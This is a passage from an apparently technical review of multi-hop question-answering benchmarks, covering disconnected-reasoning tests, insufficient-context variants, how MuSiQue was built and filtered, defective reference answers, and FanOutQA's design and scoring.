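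Chen and Durrett also withheld all of the paragraphs. They turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine entities drawn at random from the paragraphs, and trained a model on only the question and the ten options. It chose correctly 68.0 per cent of the time, while two models that could read the paragraphs reached 68.8 and 70.0 per cent. Many options were the wrong type of answer for the question. More carefully chosen options might have reduced this problem, but the result is a reason for caution about multiple-choice versions of multi-hop datasets, because the options themselves act as evidence. HotpotQA's original format avoids this by offering no options.

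A model may also lose little when evidence is missing because it can't use that evidence effectively when it has it. In *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained and tested models on HotpotQA's non-comparison questions, first with only the paragraph that contains the answer and then with both gold paragraphs in order. The second paragraph raised BERT's F1 only from 77.86 to 79.15. Adding a component that compares the answer paragraph separately with the question and with the other gold paragraph raised F1 to 80.77.

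The component could have helped by using the extra paragraph or simply by making the model bigger. To find out which, the researchers tested it on HotpotQA's original baseline model. With the component and two copies of the answer paragraph, the model scored 70.23, about the same as without the component. With the component and both gold paragraphs, it scored 74.26. The other paragraph therefore contained useful information, and ordinary models of 2019 failed to use much of it. A withholding test that uses a weak model can thus make a dataset look easier to shortcut than it is.

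After these results, some dataset makers ran the test on their own questions. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* reports that a single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on 2WikiMultihopQA than on HotpotQA.

### The disconnected-reasoning test

Testing a model with a built-in limit can show that shortcuts exist, but not how much of an ordinary model's score might come from them. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) introduced DiRe (short for "disconnected reasoning"), a test for any model that gives a confidence score with its answers.

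Let Q be a question, C its context (the set of supplied paragraphs), A the correct answer, and F the gold paragraphs within C. Split F into two parts, F₁ and F₂, so that each part has at least one paragraph and no paragraph is in both. This gives two reduced contexts:

C \ F₂, which is everything except F₂

C \ F₁, which is everything except F₁

The model answers Q from each reduced context in a separate run. Call the answers a₁ and a₂, and the model's confidence in them s(a₁) and s(a₂). The merging rule simply keeps the more confident answer. The model meets the DiRe condition on this question if, for at least one way of splitting F,

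A = argmax s(a), over a in {a₁, a₂}

The merged answer is then correct even though the model never had all the gold evidence in a single run. When the task is to name the supporting facts, the merging rule pools the two lists, and the model meets the condition if the pooled list is exactly F.

There is only one way to split two gold paragraphs into two groups, but there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n of them, which gives three splits for a three-hop question and seven for a four-hop one. The test tries every split and uses the one with the best merged score, because a model might link the first two hops properly and skip only the connection to the third.

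Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about which country became independent when the cold war began. One gold paragraph dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. Suppose no other paragraph mentions a country becoming independent. The confidence values in this example are invented.

| Context | What the model can find | Answer | Confidence |
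|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cold war paragraph | India became independent | India | 0.8 |
| Without the India paragraph | The cold war began in 1947 | Soviet Union | 0.3 |
| Merged | | India | |

The merged answer is correct, so the model meets the condition. It only had to find a country that became independent, and the date of the Cold War made no difference.

Suppose the context also includes a distractor saying that Ghana became independent in 1957. With all the paragraphs, a model can still compare the years and choose India. Without the cold war paragraph, it has no year to compare them with and may well answer "Ghana". If it is more confident in that answer than in its other one, the merged answer is wrong and the model doesn't meet the condition. It might also guess India by luck, and the test would then count the guess as disconnected reasoning.

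To score a model on a whole dataset, the researchers take the smaller of two numbers for each question, the model's F1 with the full context and its merged F1, and average these minimums:

DiRe score of a model = average of min(F1 with full context, merged F1)

In the version without Ghana, the model has an F1 of 1 on both the full and reduced contexts, so the whole point counts as obtainable by disconnected reasoning. In the version with Ghana, if the merged answer from the reduced contexts is wrong, the lower of the two scores is 0 and the whole point counts as connected reasoning. Taking the lower score excludes questions that the model happens to get right from the reduced contexts but wrong from the full one, since these never counted toward its ordinary F1. Subtracting the DiRe score from the ordinary F1 gives the share that the researchers attribute to connected reasoning.

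To score a dataset, the researchers instead train a strong model on the reduced contexts, so that it learns the most useful shortcuts, and take its merged F1. This estimates how high a system could score on the dataset by exploiting shortcuts.

### What the test found about XLNet

Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a 2019 pretrained language model that could read all ten HotpotQA paragraphs together. Its answers scored 71.9 F1. They estimated that disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 points, leaving about 17.5 for connected reasoning. Their version of the 2018 baseline scored 60.2 F1, with roughly the same connected share. On a stricter measure, which requires both the answer and the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet gained 14 points over the baseline but only 3 in connected reasoning.

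The models had never trained on contexts with missing gold paragraphs, so the unfamiliar inputs might have distorted their behaviour. The researchers therefore also tested them after a little extra training, on 1 per cent and then on 5 per cent of the reduced contexts. The results barely changed, and the figures above are averages over the three versions. As a further check, they tested an XLNet model that reads one paragraph at a time. Its merged score was almost identical to its ordinary score, as expected for a model that can't connect information across paragraphs.

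HotpotQA also did badly, because XLNet trained on the reduced contexts still reached a merged F1 of 59.8 on answers and 91.2 on naming the two gold paragraphs. A system can therefore find the right paragraphs without working out how they are related. The same group, Trivedi and colleagues, later compared datasets with a stronger model and found DiRe scores of 68.8 for HotpotQA and 37.8 for MuSiQue.

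These results are good reasons to distrust the 2020 HotpotQA leaderboard as a measure of progress in combining facts, but they are weaker evidence about what XLNet did when it had all ten paragraphs. The graduate students in Min and colleagues' study could answer most bridge questions with a paragraph missing, but that doesn't show that the students who had every paragraph ignored the extra one. Similarly, a model's success on reduced contexts shows only that it could have taken the shortcut. The 54.4 points are best read as the most that disconnected reasoning could explain, as far as this test can detect it.

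The gap matters more as models improve, because stronger models are usually better both at connecting facts and at guessing from partial evidence. A model that answered every HotpotQA question correctly by following both hops, but could also guess as well as XLNet when a paragraph was missing, would score at most about 46 out of 100 for connected reasoning. The remaining points come from questions that can be answered through shortcuts, so a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

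Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with memory. A model that has memorized when the cold war began can connect that year to the paragraph on India without being given the other paragraph. The test counts this as disconnected reasoning, even though the model connected two facts. Models in 2020 had memorized far fewer facts than current ones, so the same test would probably give the wrong result on more questions today. The same caution applies to *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 2026 models by deleting evidence one step at a time.

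### Adding questions with insufficient context

A solver that connects facts should detect when one is missing. If the Cold War paragraph is removed, such a solver has a country and a year but nothing to match them with, while a solver that only looks for a newly independent country answers as before. Trivedi and colleagues used this difference to design a remedy that works on any dataset with marked gold evidence.

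One test replaces each two-hop question with three versions. Two have insufficient context because each lacks one of the two gold paragraphs. The third has both gold paragraphs but lacks a randomly chosen distractor, so all three versions have the same number of paragraphs and the model can't use length to identify the sufficient one. The model must label each version as sufficient or insufficient and answer the sufficient one. If it gets any label wrong, it scores 0 on the question. Otherwise, its score is the usual F1 on the answer. A model that gives every version the same label therefore scores 0.

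Adding insufficient contexts lowered the dataset's DiRe score on answers from 59.8 to 40.7. The XLNet model that reads one paragraph at a time dropped from 67.4 F1 to 44.1. The remaining 40.7 points show that this method also has a shortcut, because a model can check for each gold paragraph separately. For example, it can look for one paragraph about a country's independence and another about the start of the cold war, and call the context sufficient if it finds both, without comparing the years. An earlier method, which added deceptive paragraphs, was less effective. On a measure that combines answers and supporting sentences, it left a DiRe score of 47, compared with 36 for the insufficient contexts and 33 for both methods together.

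Because a harder test isn't necessarily a better one, the researchers checked two other possible reasons for the lower scores. One was the scoring rule, which gives no credit for a group of questions if any answer in it is wrong. To test this, they made three copies of each question, removed a random distractor from each, and required correct answers on all three. Exact match barely fell, so grouping alone wasn't the cause.

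Some contexts labelled "insufficient" may still have contained enough evidence to answer the question. One question asks whether Greg Costikyan and John Dolmayan had the same profession. After Dolmayan's paragraph is removed, a distractor about System of a Down still lists him as the band's drummer. Crowd workers found such a substitute in 2 of 115 cases. Since every question has eight distractors, the researchers estimated that a careful person would lose about 6 points of exact match because of mislabelled contexts. XLNet lost about 18, so these contexts could explain perhaps a third of its drop.

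Tests with insufficient context became common. One version of MuSiQue pairs every answerable question with an unanswerable counterpart. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to systems that search for their own evidence, and used a language model to label whether the text a system received was enough to answer the question. With insufficient text, leading models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, but they also answered 35 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly. Correct answers remained common even after the researchers removed questions that a model could answer with no text at all. A model may have guessed from partial evidence or filled a gap from memory, and the final answer doesn't show which.

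Deleting a paragraph also makes a detectable difference to the context. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on surface features of MuSiQue contexts, such as length and word overlap with the question. Given an intact context and the same one with a hop removed, it ranked the intact one higher 92.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Gold paragraphs tend to resemble the question, so removing one makes the whole context resemble it less. Trivedi and colleagues had equalised the number of paragraphs but not this resemblance, which a model can learn to detect without following any chain of facts.

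## MuSiQue: questions composed from single-hop questions

Adding insufficient contexts made HotpotQA harder to solve through shortcuts but left its questions unchanged. For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues started from single-hop questions, tested which ones depended on each other, and joined only those, rather than collecting multi-hop questions first and then looking for shortcuts.

MuSiQue's method would have rejected a HotpotQA question that asks about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a solver can skip the first hop of identifying the author as Kurt Vonnegut.

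### When reasoning pays better than guessing

Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability p when it has the results of the earlier hops, and that success on one hop is independent of success on another. By the intended route, it answers a question of k hops with probability at most

pᵏ

Suppose it also has a probability r, no larger than p, of answering a hop correctly without the earlier results. It can then ignore everything except the last hop and succeed with a probability of up to r, however long the question is. A dataset therefore rewards the intended route only if

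r < pᵏ

If a model gets each hop right with probability p = 0.9, reasoning through every hop succeeds at most 81 per cent of the time on two-hop questions, 73 per cent on three-hop questions and 66 per cent on four-hop questions. A model that could guess the last hop correctly 70 per cent of the time should therefore reason through two- and three-hop questions but guess on four-hop ones. Adding hops leaves this shortcut available and makes it more attractive relative to reasoning.

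Whether the inequality holds also depends on the model. With p = 0.7, the intended route succeeds at most 24 per cent of the time on four hops, so even a poor guess at the last hop may do better. A weak model can therefore score higher by guessing on the same dataset where a strong model does better by reasoning.

### The MuSiQue condition

Trivedi and colleagues turned this idea into a test that a program can run on each question. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the sub-questions and a₁, a₂ and so on their answers. Let C be the supplied paragraphs and M a strong trained model. Where sub-question qᵢ mentions the answer aⱼ of an earlier one, write qᵢ[aⱼ blanked] for the same sub-question with that mention removed. The MuSiQue condition has two parts:

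M(qᵢ[aⱼ blanked]; C) ≠ aᵢ, for every qᵢ that depends on a qⱼ

M(qᵢ; no paragraphs) ≠ aᵢ, for every qᵢ

The model must fail on any sub-question whose bridge entity is missing, and on every sub-question when it must answer from memory. In the Namibia example, it must be unable to answer "Who succeeded ___?" even with the paragraphs, and unable to answer both "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" without them.

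A question can meet the condition even though one paragraph is enough to answer it, because the full question contains information that the blanked sub-question lacks. The full question still mentions the first President of Namibia, which is all a solver needs to take the shortcut through Pohamba's article.

### Choosing and pairing the single-hop questions

The single-hop questions came from five existing datasets based on the English Wikipedia: SQuAD, Natural Questions, MLQA, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. Each came with a paragraph and an answer. Faults in this material become more common when questions are joined. If 5 per cent of the single-hop questions were faulty, about 19 per cent of four-hop questions would contain at least one faulty hop.

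The researchers discarded a question if none of five trained models gave an answer that shared a word with the reference answer. This removed annotation errors, but presumably also some sound questions that were too hard for the models of the time. The researchers also dropped questions whose answer did not appear in the paragraph. They excluded paragraphs with fewer than 20 words because these made questions too easy, and paragraphs with more than 300 because these would have made the final context too long.

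A program then paired two questions if the answer to the first was a named entity that the second mentioned, the answer to the second did not appear in the first, and the two had different paragraphs. Because one name can refer to several things, the program kept a pair only if a tagger assigned both mentions the same type, a Wikipedia search returned the same top result for both, and an entity-linking model linked both to the same article. Crowd workers who later checked the links rejected only 8 per cent of them.

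Two filters then applied the MuSiQue condition. Both used Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs, and tested each model on questions it had not been trained on.

The memory filter tested the first question of each pair. Two Longformer models tried to answer it without seeing a paragraph, and the question passed if their average F1 was below 0.5. About 74.5 per cent of these questions passed.

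The blanking filter tested whether models could answer the second question with the bridge entity removed. Two Longformer models received the gold paragraph and nine distractors, and had to give the answer and name the supporting paragraph. A question passed if the average F1 of the answers was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models did not identify the supporting paragraph perfectly. Only 26.5 per cent passed, so joining questions just because they share an entity would have produced mostly questions with a shortcut.

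The researchers set these thresholds by reading sample predictions and judging when an answer was essentially correct. For instance, "President Barack Obama" has an F1 of 0.8 against "Barack Obama". They describe the thresholds as a trade-off between the size of the dataset and the number of shortcuts left in it. If one model answered a question correctly and the other got it entirely wrong, their average F1 was 0.5, so the question could stay in the dataset.

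For simplicity, the researchers applied the memory filter only to the first question of each pair, so the last hop of a multi-hop question, which supplies the final answer, never had to pass it.

### Longer questions, separate splits and similar distractors

A program can chain the surviving pairs together. Trivedi and colleagues used six arrangements, listed here with examples, most of which are reworded.

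| Arrangement | Hops | Depth | Example | Results of the hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 | Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? | Sam Nujoma, Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| Chain | 3 | 3 | What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | Belfast, Northern Ireland, pound sterling |
| Two single hops that meet at the last hop | 3 | 2 | When did the chain that gave McDonaldization its name first open in Horndean's country? | McDonald's and England, 1974 |
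| Chain | 4 | 4 | When did Napoleon occupy the city where the mother of the woman who made Louis XVI style fashionable at court died? | Marie Antoinette, Maria Theresa, Vienna, 1805 |
| Two single hops that meet, then one more | 4 | 3 | How many Germans live in the colony that Prazeres's country held on Aruba's continent? | South America and Portugal, Brazil, 5 million |
| A chain of two and a single hop that meet at the last hop | 4 | 3 | When did Malakoff's captors reach the region where Philipsburg lies? | Saint Martin then Caribbean, and the French, 1625 |

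Most MuSiQue questions are chains. Bänziger and colleagues extracted 2,066 chains from the 2,417 questions in the development set. Scores on the whole set are therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles branches, and they don't measure comparison at all, because MuSiQue has no comparison questions.

The program limited the length of questions and let each bridge entity appear in at most 25 questions and each single-hop question in at most 100. With this much reuse, a model that has seen a last hop in training can repeat its answer in a new question without reading about the other hops. To prevent this, the researchers split the data so that no training question shared a sub-question, an intermediate or final answer, or a gold paragraph with any development or test question. They also kept the overlap between the development and test sets small.

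| Set | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,376 | 4,387 | 1,175 | 19,938 |
| Development | 1,252 | 760 | 405 | 2,417 |
| Test | 1,271 | 763 | 425 | 2,459 |

Four-hop questions, the longest in MuSiQue, make up 17 per cent of the development set but only 6 per cent of the training set.

The distractors among each question's 20 paragraphs come from the gold paragraphs of other single-hop questions. If they came from Wikipedia at large, a model could learn to pick out the gold paragraphs, because paragraphs that question writers chose differ from ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs.

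### Writing the questions and removing the evidence

At this stage, each item was still a list of sub-questions. The researchers gave 100 workers on Mechanical Turk a trial of 20 items each and hired 17. A worker saw the sub-questions with their paragraphs, checked that the links were sound, and wrote one question that used all the information and had the same answer as the last hop. Workers earned 25 cents for a two-hop question, 40 cents for three hops and 60 cents for four. After each of nine batches, the researchers read 10 to 20 questions from every worker and sent comments where needed. MuSiQue's workers, unlike HotpotQA's, chose only the wording, so they could not save effort by writing a single-hop question.

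The result is *MuSiQue-Ans*, which has 24,814 answerable questions. *MuSiQue-Full* doubles this by adding an unanswerable version of each question. A program picks one sub-question at random and builds a context in which no paragraph contains its answer. If it picks the first hop of the Namibia question, no paragraph in the new context mentions Sam Nujoma. This is stricter than deleting one gold paragraph, which can leave the same information in another paragraph, such as the distractor that still listed John Dolmayan as a drummer. One of the researchers checked 50 items from *MuSiQue-Full* and agreed with 45 of the labels.

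### How MuSiQue compares with the earlier datasets

Trivedi and colleagues ran the same tests on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and *MuSiQue-Ans*. They trained every model on about 20,000 questions per dataset because MuSiQue has no more than that. They tested an end-to-end Longformer, which read all the paragraphs at once, and a model that first selected a few paragraphs and then answered from them. They also tested a step-by-step model, which split the question into sub-questions and answered them in order, inserting each answer into the next sub-question. The table gives answer F1 on the development sets.

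| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | *MuSiQue-Ans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best multi-hop model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Gap between people and best model | 9.6 | 3.4 | 28.2 |
| HotpotQA's 2018 baseline model | 51.0 | 52.7 | 13.6 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
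| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The gap between people and models was about three times as wide on MuSiQue as on HotpotQA. Some of this difference may come from the amount of training data. With the full training sets, the end-to-end model reached 78.4 on HotpotQA and 87.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it beat the human score. MuSiQue is too small to test whether more data would have closed its gap too.

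The one-paragraph model scored about half as much on MuSiQue as on the other two datasets. A model that was not given the question scored 50.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and only 3.4 on MuSiQue. Both results are good evidence that the construction removed many shortcuts.

The DiRe scores are weaker evidence than they look, because every model did worse on MuSiQue. The select-and-answer model, on which the DiRe scores are based, scored 47.3 with all the evidence, and disconnected reasoning could reach 80 per cent of that. The proportion is also 80 per cent for 2WikiMultihopQA (63.4 of 79.5), and it is 92 per cent for HotpotQA (68.8 of 74.9). MuSiQue was therefore much harder than 2WikiMultihopQA for the models of the time, but the points they did score were no more likely to require connected reasoning.

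The best step-by-step model scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three and 28.1 on four. This is roughly the pᵏ decline expected of a model that answers each of k hops correctly with probability p of about 0.76. The end-to-end model scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops, as one would expect if it mostly guesses the last hop, although longer questions may also contain more clues.

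Planning is only part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave the step-by-step model the correct sub-questions, its F1 rose by 9.4 points but remained well below the human score. Small recent models still make errors in answering the hops. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had models of two to nine billion parameters follow MuSiQue's sub-questions to produce their own training labels. In the first round, on two-hop questions, 45 per cent of the smallest model's labels and 65 per cent of the largest model's were correct, and most errors occurred at the final step.

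On *MuSiQue-Full*, as in the earlier test with insufficient contexts, a model scores zero on a pair if it misjudges whether the context is sufficient in either version. The one-paragraph model's F1 on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3, because it cannot detect that a different paragraph is missing. The multi-hop models lost 14 to 18 points, and the best of them fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

### Which steps made the difference

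The researchers also rebuilt the dataset several times, changing one step each time, and retrained three of the models. The table again gives answer F1.

| Version of the dataset | One paragraph | Paragraphs only | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MuSiQue-Ans* | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the memory and blanking filters | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With a random split | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
| With distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |
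| With 10 paragraphs instead of 20 | 28.0 | 5.5 | 54.1 |

Without the filters, the one-paragraph model did almost as well as the model given the full context, so combining paragraphs gave almost no advantage. The comparison is slightly uneven because a language model, rather than crowd workers, worded the unfiltered questions.

How the questions were split mattered even more. With a random split, the end-to-end model scored 87.3, better than people do on the real dataset, but a model that never saw the question scored 69.5. The 24,814 questions have only 4,132 different final answers and draw on 7,676 gold paragraphs, so a random split puts many of the same paragraphs and answers on both sides. A model can then learn which answer goes with which paragraph. Anyone who builds multi-hop questions by recombining single-hop ones faces the same problem and could mistake a high score on a random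 split for excellent reasoning.

The split protects only against overlap within MuSiQue. Language models now train on large parts of the web, including Wikipedia, so their training data may include the paragraphs or even the source datasets.

The choice of distractors mainly affected how easily a model could recognise the gold paragraphs. With 20 paragraphs and distractors from all of Wikipedia, a model that never saw the question identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4, compared with 0.0 when the distractors were MuSiQue's own.

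### Limits of the filters

To check the finished dataset, the researchers retrained the filter models on the final training data and ran them on the development set. Only 26.5 per cent of the original candidate follow-up questions had passed the blanking filter. In the finished dataset 79.0 per cent passed, so about one in five still failed. Of the first questions, 87.7 per cent passed the memory filter.

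The filters also removed only what Longformer could guess. The researchers worried that this might make MuSiQue unfairly hard for models of the same family, so they included HotpotQA's 2018 baseline, which has a different design. Its score of 13.6 suggests that the difficulty is not limited to one family, but stronger models might still guess the answers to the remaining questions. Replacing Longformer with T5-large, another model of the period, already raised the select-and-answer score by 6.1 points. Tao and colleagues found that three 2026 models correctly answered 87.4 per cent of 790 MuSiQue questions on average, and usually still gave the right answer when a gold paragraph was removed.

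The blanking filter probably also made the questions stranger. People who ask about something they can't name tend to describe it, and a good description often identifies the answer without the name. The filter discards such questions and keeps vague ones that fit many entities, such as when somebody died or what a place belongs to. The program then joins these wherever an entity matches, whether or not anyone would want to ask the combined question. Few people, for example, would be likely to look up who captured Malakoff and what region Philipsburg is in to find out when the French arrived in the Caribbean.

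Odd questions are acceptable in a test of combining facts, since a model is less likely to have seen the answer to an odd chain stated somewhere. But they make MuSiQue a poor sample of the questions people ask, and a model's score on it may not predict well how useful the model would be to those people.

### Awkward wording, second answers and faulty references

Human scores give some indication of how clear the questions are. Three workers answered each of 125 *MuSiQue-Ans* questions, and their most common answer scored 78.0 F1 against the reference. The best of the three answers scored 88.6, about the same as on 2WikiMultihopQA (89.0) and a little below HotpotQA (91.8). The workers found the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 93.9, so they lost most of their points on the answer itself. Their answers scored 84.1 against one another, higher than against the reference. Part of this gap arises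 because the researchers compared each worker's answer with two others but with only one reference. The rest may come from references that are wrong or are only one of several right answers.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, looked for such second answers automatically. Five language models with a search tool answered each training question 16 times. The researchers discarded all the answers of any model that never found the reference answer, and any other answers that meant the same as it. They accepted a remaining answer only if at least three of four other language models judged that the search results supported it. People who checked 100 accepted answers agreed with 96 per cent of them.

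With this method, the researchers found at least one other valid answer for 27.6 per cent of MuSiQue's training questions. They then applied the verification to the evaluation sets and found alternatives for 19.7 per cent of MuSiQue's questions, 11.1 per cent of HotpotQA's and 8.6 per cent of 2WikiMultihopQA's. One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love?". The performer, Rodney Crowell, recorded for labels belonging to Warner and to Sony, but the reference answer is only Warner Music Group.

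Composition probably explains much of the difference between datasets. A second answer already existed for 19.3 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions, one of MuSiQue's sources, and each added hop is another place where the reasoning paths can diverge. The models in this study searched all of Wikipedia. A solver given only MuSiQue's 20 paragraphs may find evidence for just one of the answers, so the figures are more worrying for tests that use all of Wikipedia than for the original format.

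Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MARCH*, also found that ambiguous questions tend to have more hops. They counted a question as ambiguous only if four language models agreed. In samples of 1,000 training questions each, the ambiguous questions averaged 2.44 hops and the unambiguous ones 2.07. The models applied a broad definition that included questions more specific than necessary, so many of the flagged questions may not confuse a reader.

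In *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (2024), a student with a master's degree in computer science read 100 questions from a set derived from MuSiQue and judged that 9 could be answered by matching keywords. That is low compared with what Min and colleagues found in HotpotQA, but one reader's judgement is a weaker test than a trained model's success.

Tao and colleagues removed seven of 80 sampled questions because the question or its reference answer was defective. One asks for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. The reference answer is Ahmad Shah Qajar, but Mahmoud Mirza is also his father's child, and all nine models tested gave his name. Another asks which team the BBC's African Footballer of the Year for 2017 plays for and accepts only Egypt's national team, while the models named his club. A third asks which mountain one can see from Portland, where several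 are visible. The worst is a four-hop question about a people expelled from the natural border between Thailand and another country, which identifies that people through coins a Somali empire issued to proclaim its independence. The researchers could not interpret this as a single question.

Seven in 80 is about 9 per cent, and the true share may be higher. The researchers inspected only questions that at most two of the nine models had answered correctly, so they would have missed any faulty reference answer that most models happened to match.

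Faults on this scale matter much more when models score close to 90 per cent than when they score 50. With the seven defective questions removed, the three current models averaged 94.9 per cent on the remaining 73. If they had failed all seven, their average on the full sample would have been about 87 per cent, close to their 87.4 per cent on the larger set of 790. By that estimate, roughly two thirds of their errors in the sample came from defective questions. Their scores on the 790 questions lay within 2.6 points of one another, a smaller difference than the share of defective questions, so the unaudited set cannot reliably rank them.

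The way researchers use the dataset adds to the uncertainty. The answers to the test set are not public, so many papers, including *Explainable Multi-hop Question Generation* (2024), report scores on the 2,417 development questions. This leaves no separate set for choosing a system's settings, and some researchers choose them on the same questions they use for scoring. Zhang and colleagues list all 2,417 as their MuSiQue benchmark and chose their settings on 512 of them.

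## FanOutQA: questions that need many full articles

MuSiQue's questions have at most four hops, and the solver reads only short paragraphs. Planning a trip or reviewing a field of research takes more reading, because you have to list the candidates and then look into each one. Zhu and colleagues built FanOutQA to test models on questions that require this kind of search, using whole Wikipedia articles. The evidence for an average question spans seven articles and 172,000 tokens, about as much text as a long novel.

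### How the students wrote the questions

The question writers were 379 undergraduate and graduate students in AI or language processing courses at a US university, who earned extra credit for the work. Each question had to draw on at least five Wikipedia articles. The student also split it into sub-questions, each answerable from a single article, and supplied the answers and links. The writing took one week and ended on 20 November 2023, when the researchers saved a copy of Wikipedia so that later tests could use the same text.

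FanOutQA's instructions allowed questions that name the items, such as one about the populations of New York and Los Angeles in 1950, as well as questions that make the solver find the list of items first. The five-article rule set a minimum number of things to look up, but no minimum number of look-ups that must happen one after another.

The students submitted 1,418 questions, and the researchers removed 27 per cent of them in several rounds. A program first flagged questions whose final answer did not consist of the sub-answers, and questions that used one article for several sub-questions. The researchers then checked that each sub-answer appeared in its linked article. To find questions that could be answered from a single article, they retrieved the 30 Wikipedia articles whose titles were closest in meaning to each question, and dropped the question if any one of these contained every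 sub-answer. Finally, they used GPT-4 to help find vague questions, such as "Who are the five most famous celebrities?", and questions with missing units. They reviewed its suggestions by hand and removed near-duplicates.

The final dataset has 1,034 questions with 7,305 sub-questions, which draw on 4,121 distinct articles. A third of the questions touch on geography and more than a fifth on history, probably because the examples shown to the students leaned that way. The researchers released 310 questions with full answers and decompositions as a development set. The other 724 form the test set, for which they published only the questions and the list of articles needed.

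### Breadth and depth in one question

One sample question in the paper asks for the four Ivy League universities with the lowest endowments and the number of Nobel laureates each has. The student who wrote the question split it as follows.

| Sub-question | Article | Answer | Needs an earlier answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which four Ivy League universities have the lowest endowments? | Ivy League | Brown, Dartmouth, Cornell, Columbia | No |
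| How many Nobel laureates does Brown have? | Brown University | 11 | Yes, the list |
| How many does Dartmouth have? | Dartmouth College | 3 | Yes, the list |
| How many does Cornell have? | Cornell University | 62 | Yes, the list |
| How many does Columbia have? | Columbia University | 103 | Yes, the list |

The question has five hops but a depth of only two, because each count depends on the list and not on the other counts. A solver with a search tool can finish in two rounds by reading the Ivy League article and then fetching the other four articles at once.

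The paper's average of seven hops per question is likewise a count of sub-questions (7,305 divided by 1,034 is 7.1), many of which a solver can look up in parallel. Five of the paper's six sample questions have the same structure as the Ivy League one, a list followed by one look-up per item. The sixth, about the *How I Met Your Mother* actor, is a chain of six steps. Six samples chosen by the researchers can't show how common each type is in the whole dataset. But Zhu and colleagues record in the development files which sub-questions depend on which, so anyone can compute the depth of all 310 questions, and papers that use FanOutQA could report scores by depth as well as overall.

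The structure of a question also affects its score. Suppose a solver gets each look-up right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It completes a five-step chain with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and gets the whole Ivy League answer right with the same probability, so a score needs partial credit to distinguish breadth from depth. The solver gets the list right with probability 0.9, and each count with probability 0.9 once the list is right. On average it therefore gets 81 per cent of the counts right, compared with 59 per cent for the single answer at the end of the chain.

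FanOutQA therefore tests three parts of compositional reasoning fairly well: planning, coverage and aggregation. The solver has to work out that it needs the list first and then decide how many more articles to read, whereas HotpotQA fixes the number of articles at two. It has to cover every university, since missing one makes the answer incomplete. It also has to keep each count attached to the right name through a lot of text. FanOutQA is a weak test of long dependent chains, because a system could score well on questions like the Ivy League one and still fail to get from the actor's partner to the area of Ann Arbor.

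Some questions don't require the solver to check every item either. One asks which of the five best-selling video games does not feature physical combat. A solver that knows *Tetris* has no combat doesn't need to check the other four, and a blind guess is right one time in five. The filter looked for single articles that contain the whole answer, so it would miss a pair that together contain it. For example, Wikipedia has a list of Nobel laureates by university affiliation, so a solver might answer the Ivy League question from two articles instead of five, although the list's counts may differ from those on the universities' own pages.

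### What each setting tests

In the evidence-provided setting, the model receives only the articles in the student's decomposition. For the Ivy League question, these are the Ivy League article and the articles on Brown, Dartmouth, Cornell and Columbia. Because this selection reveals the answer to the first hop, the model can skip comparing endowments and report a count for each university whose article it has. On questions like this, the setting therefore mostly tests reading and aggregation.

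The open-book setting also tests planning and coverage, while the closed-book setting depends partly on memory. In open-book tests, the researchers' software searches live Wikipedia but returns each page as it stood when the students finished writing the questions.

In 2024, few models could read the articles whole, so the names of the settings were somewhat misleading. Zhu and colleagues cut the articles into chunks of 1,024 characters, ranked the chunks with a word-overlap search, and gave each model as many as fitted in its context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). LLaMA 2 70B had a window of 4,096 tokens, about 2 per cent of the average question's evidence. Of the seven models, only Claude 2.1 had a window large enough to hold all of that evidence, so the others depended on the right chunks being chosen even in the evidence-provided setting.

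### Why long answers score well

Loose and strict accuracy depend only on which reference strings appear in the response, so extra content is not penalized. A model that answers the Ivy League question by listing all eight universities with their correct laureate counts would get full marks on both measures without identifying the four with the lowest endowments.

Short numbers can also cause false matches, since the published formula, read literally, would find Dartmouth's "3" inside Columbia's "103". The formula can reject correct answers too. One reference string for a question about Bordeaux grapes is "Saint-Emilion and Pomerol", and a response that names the two places in the opposite order doesn't match it.

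In the 2024 closed-book results, the ranking of the seven models depended heavily on the measure. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest loose accuracy and Claude 2.1 had the lowest. On ROUGE-1, an F1 score for shared words that penalises extra text, Claude came second and Mixtral fifth.

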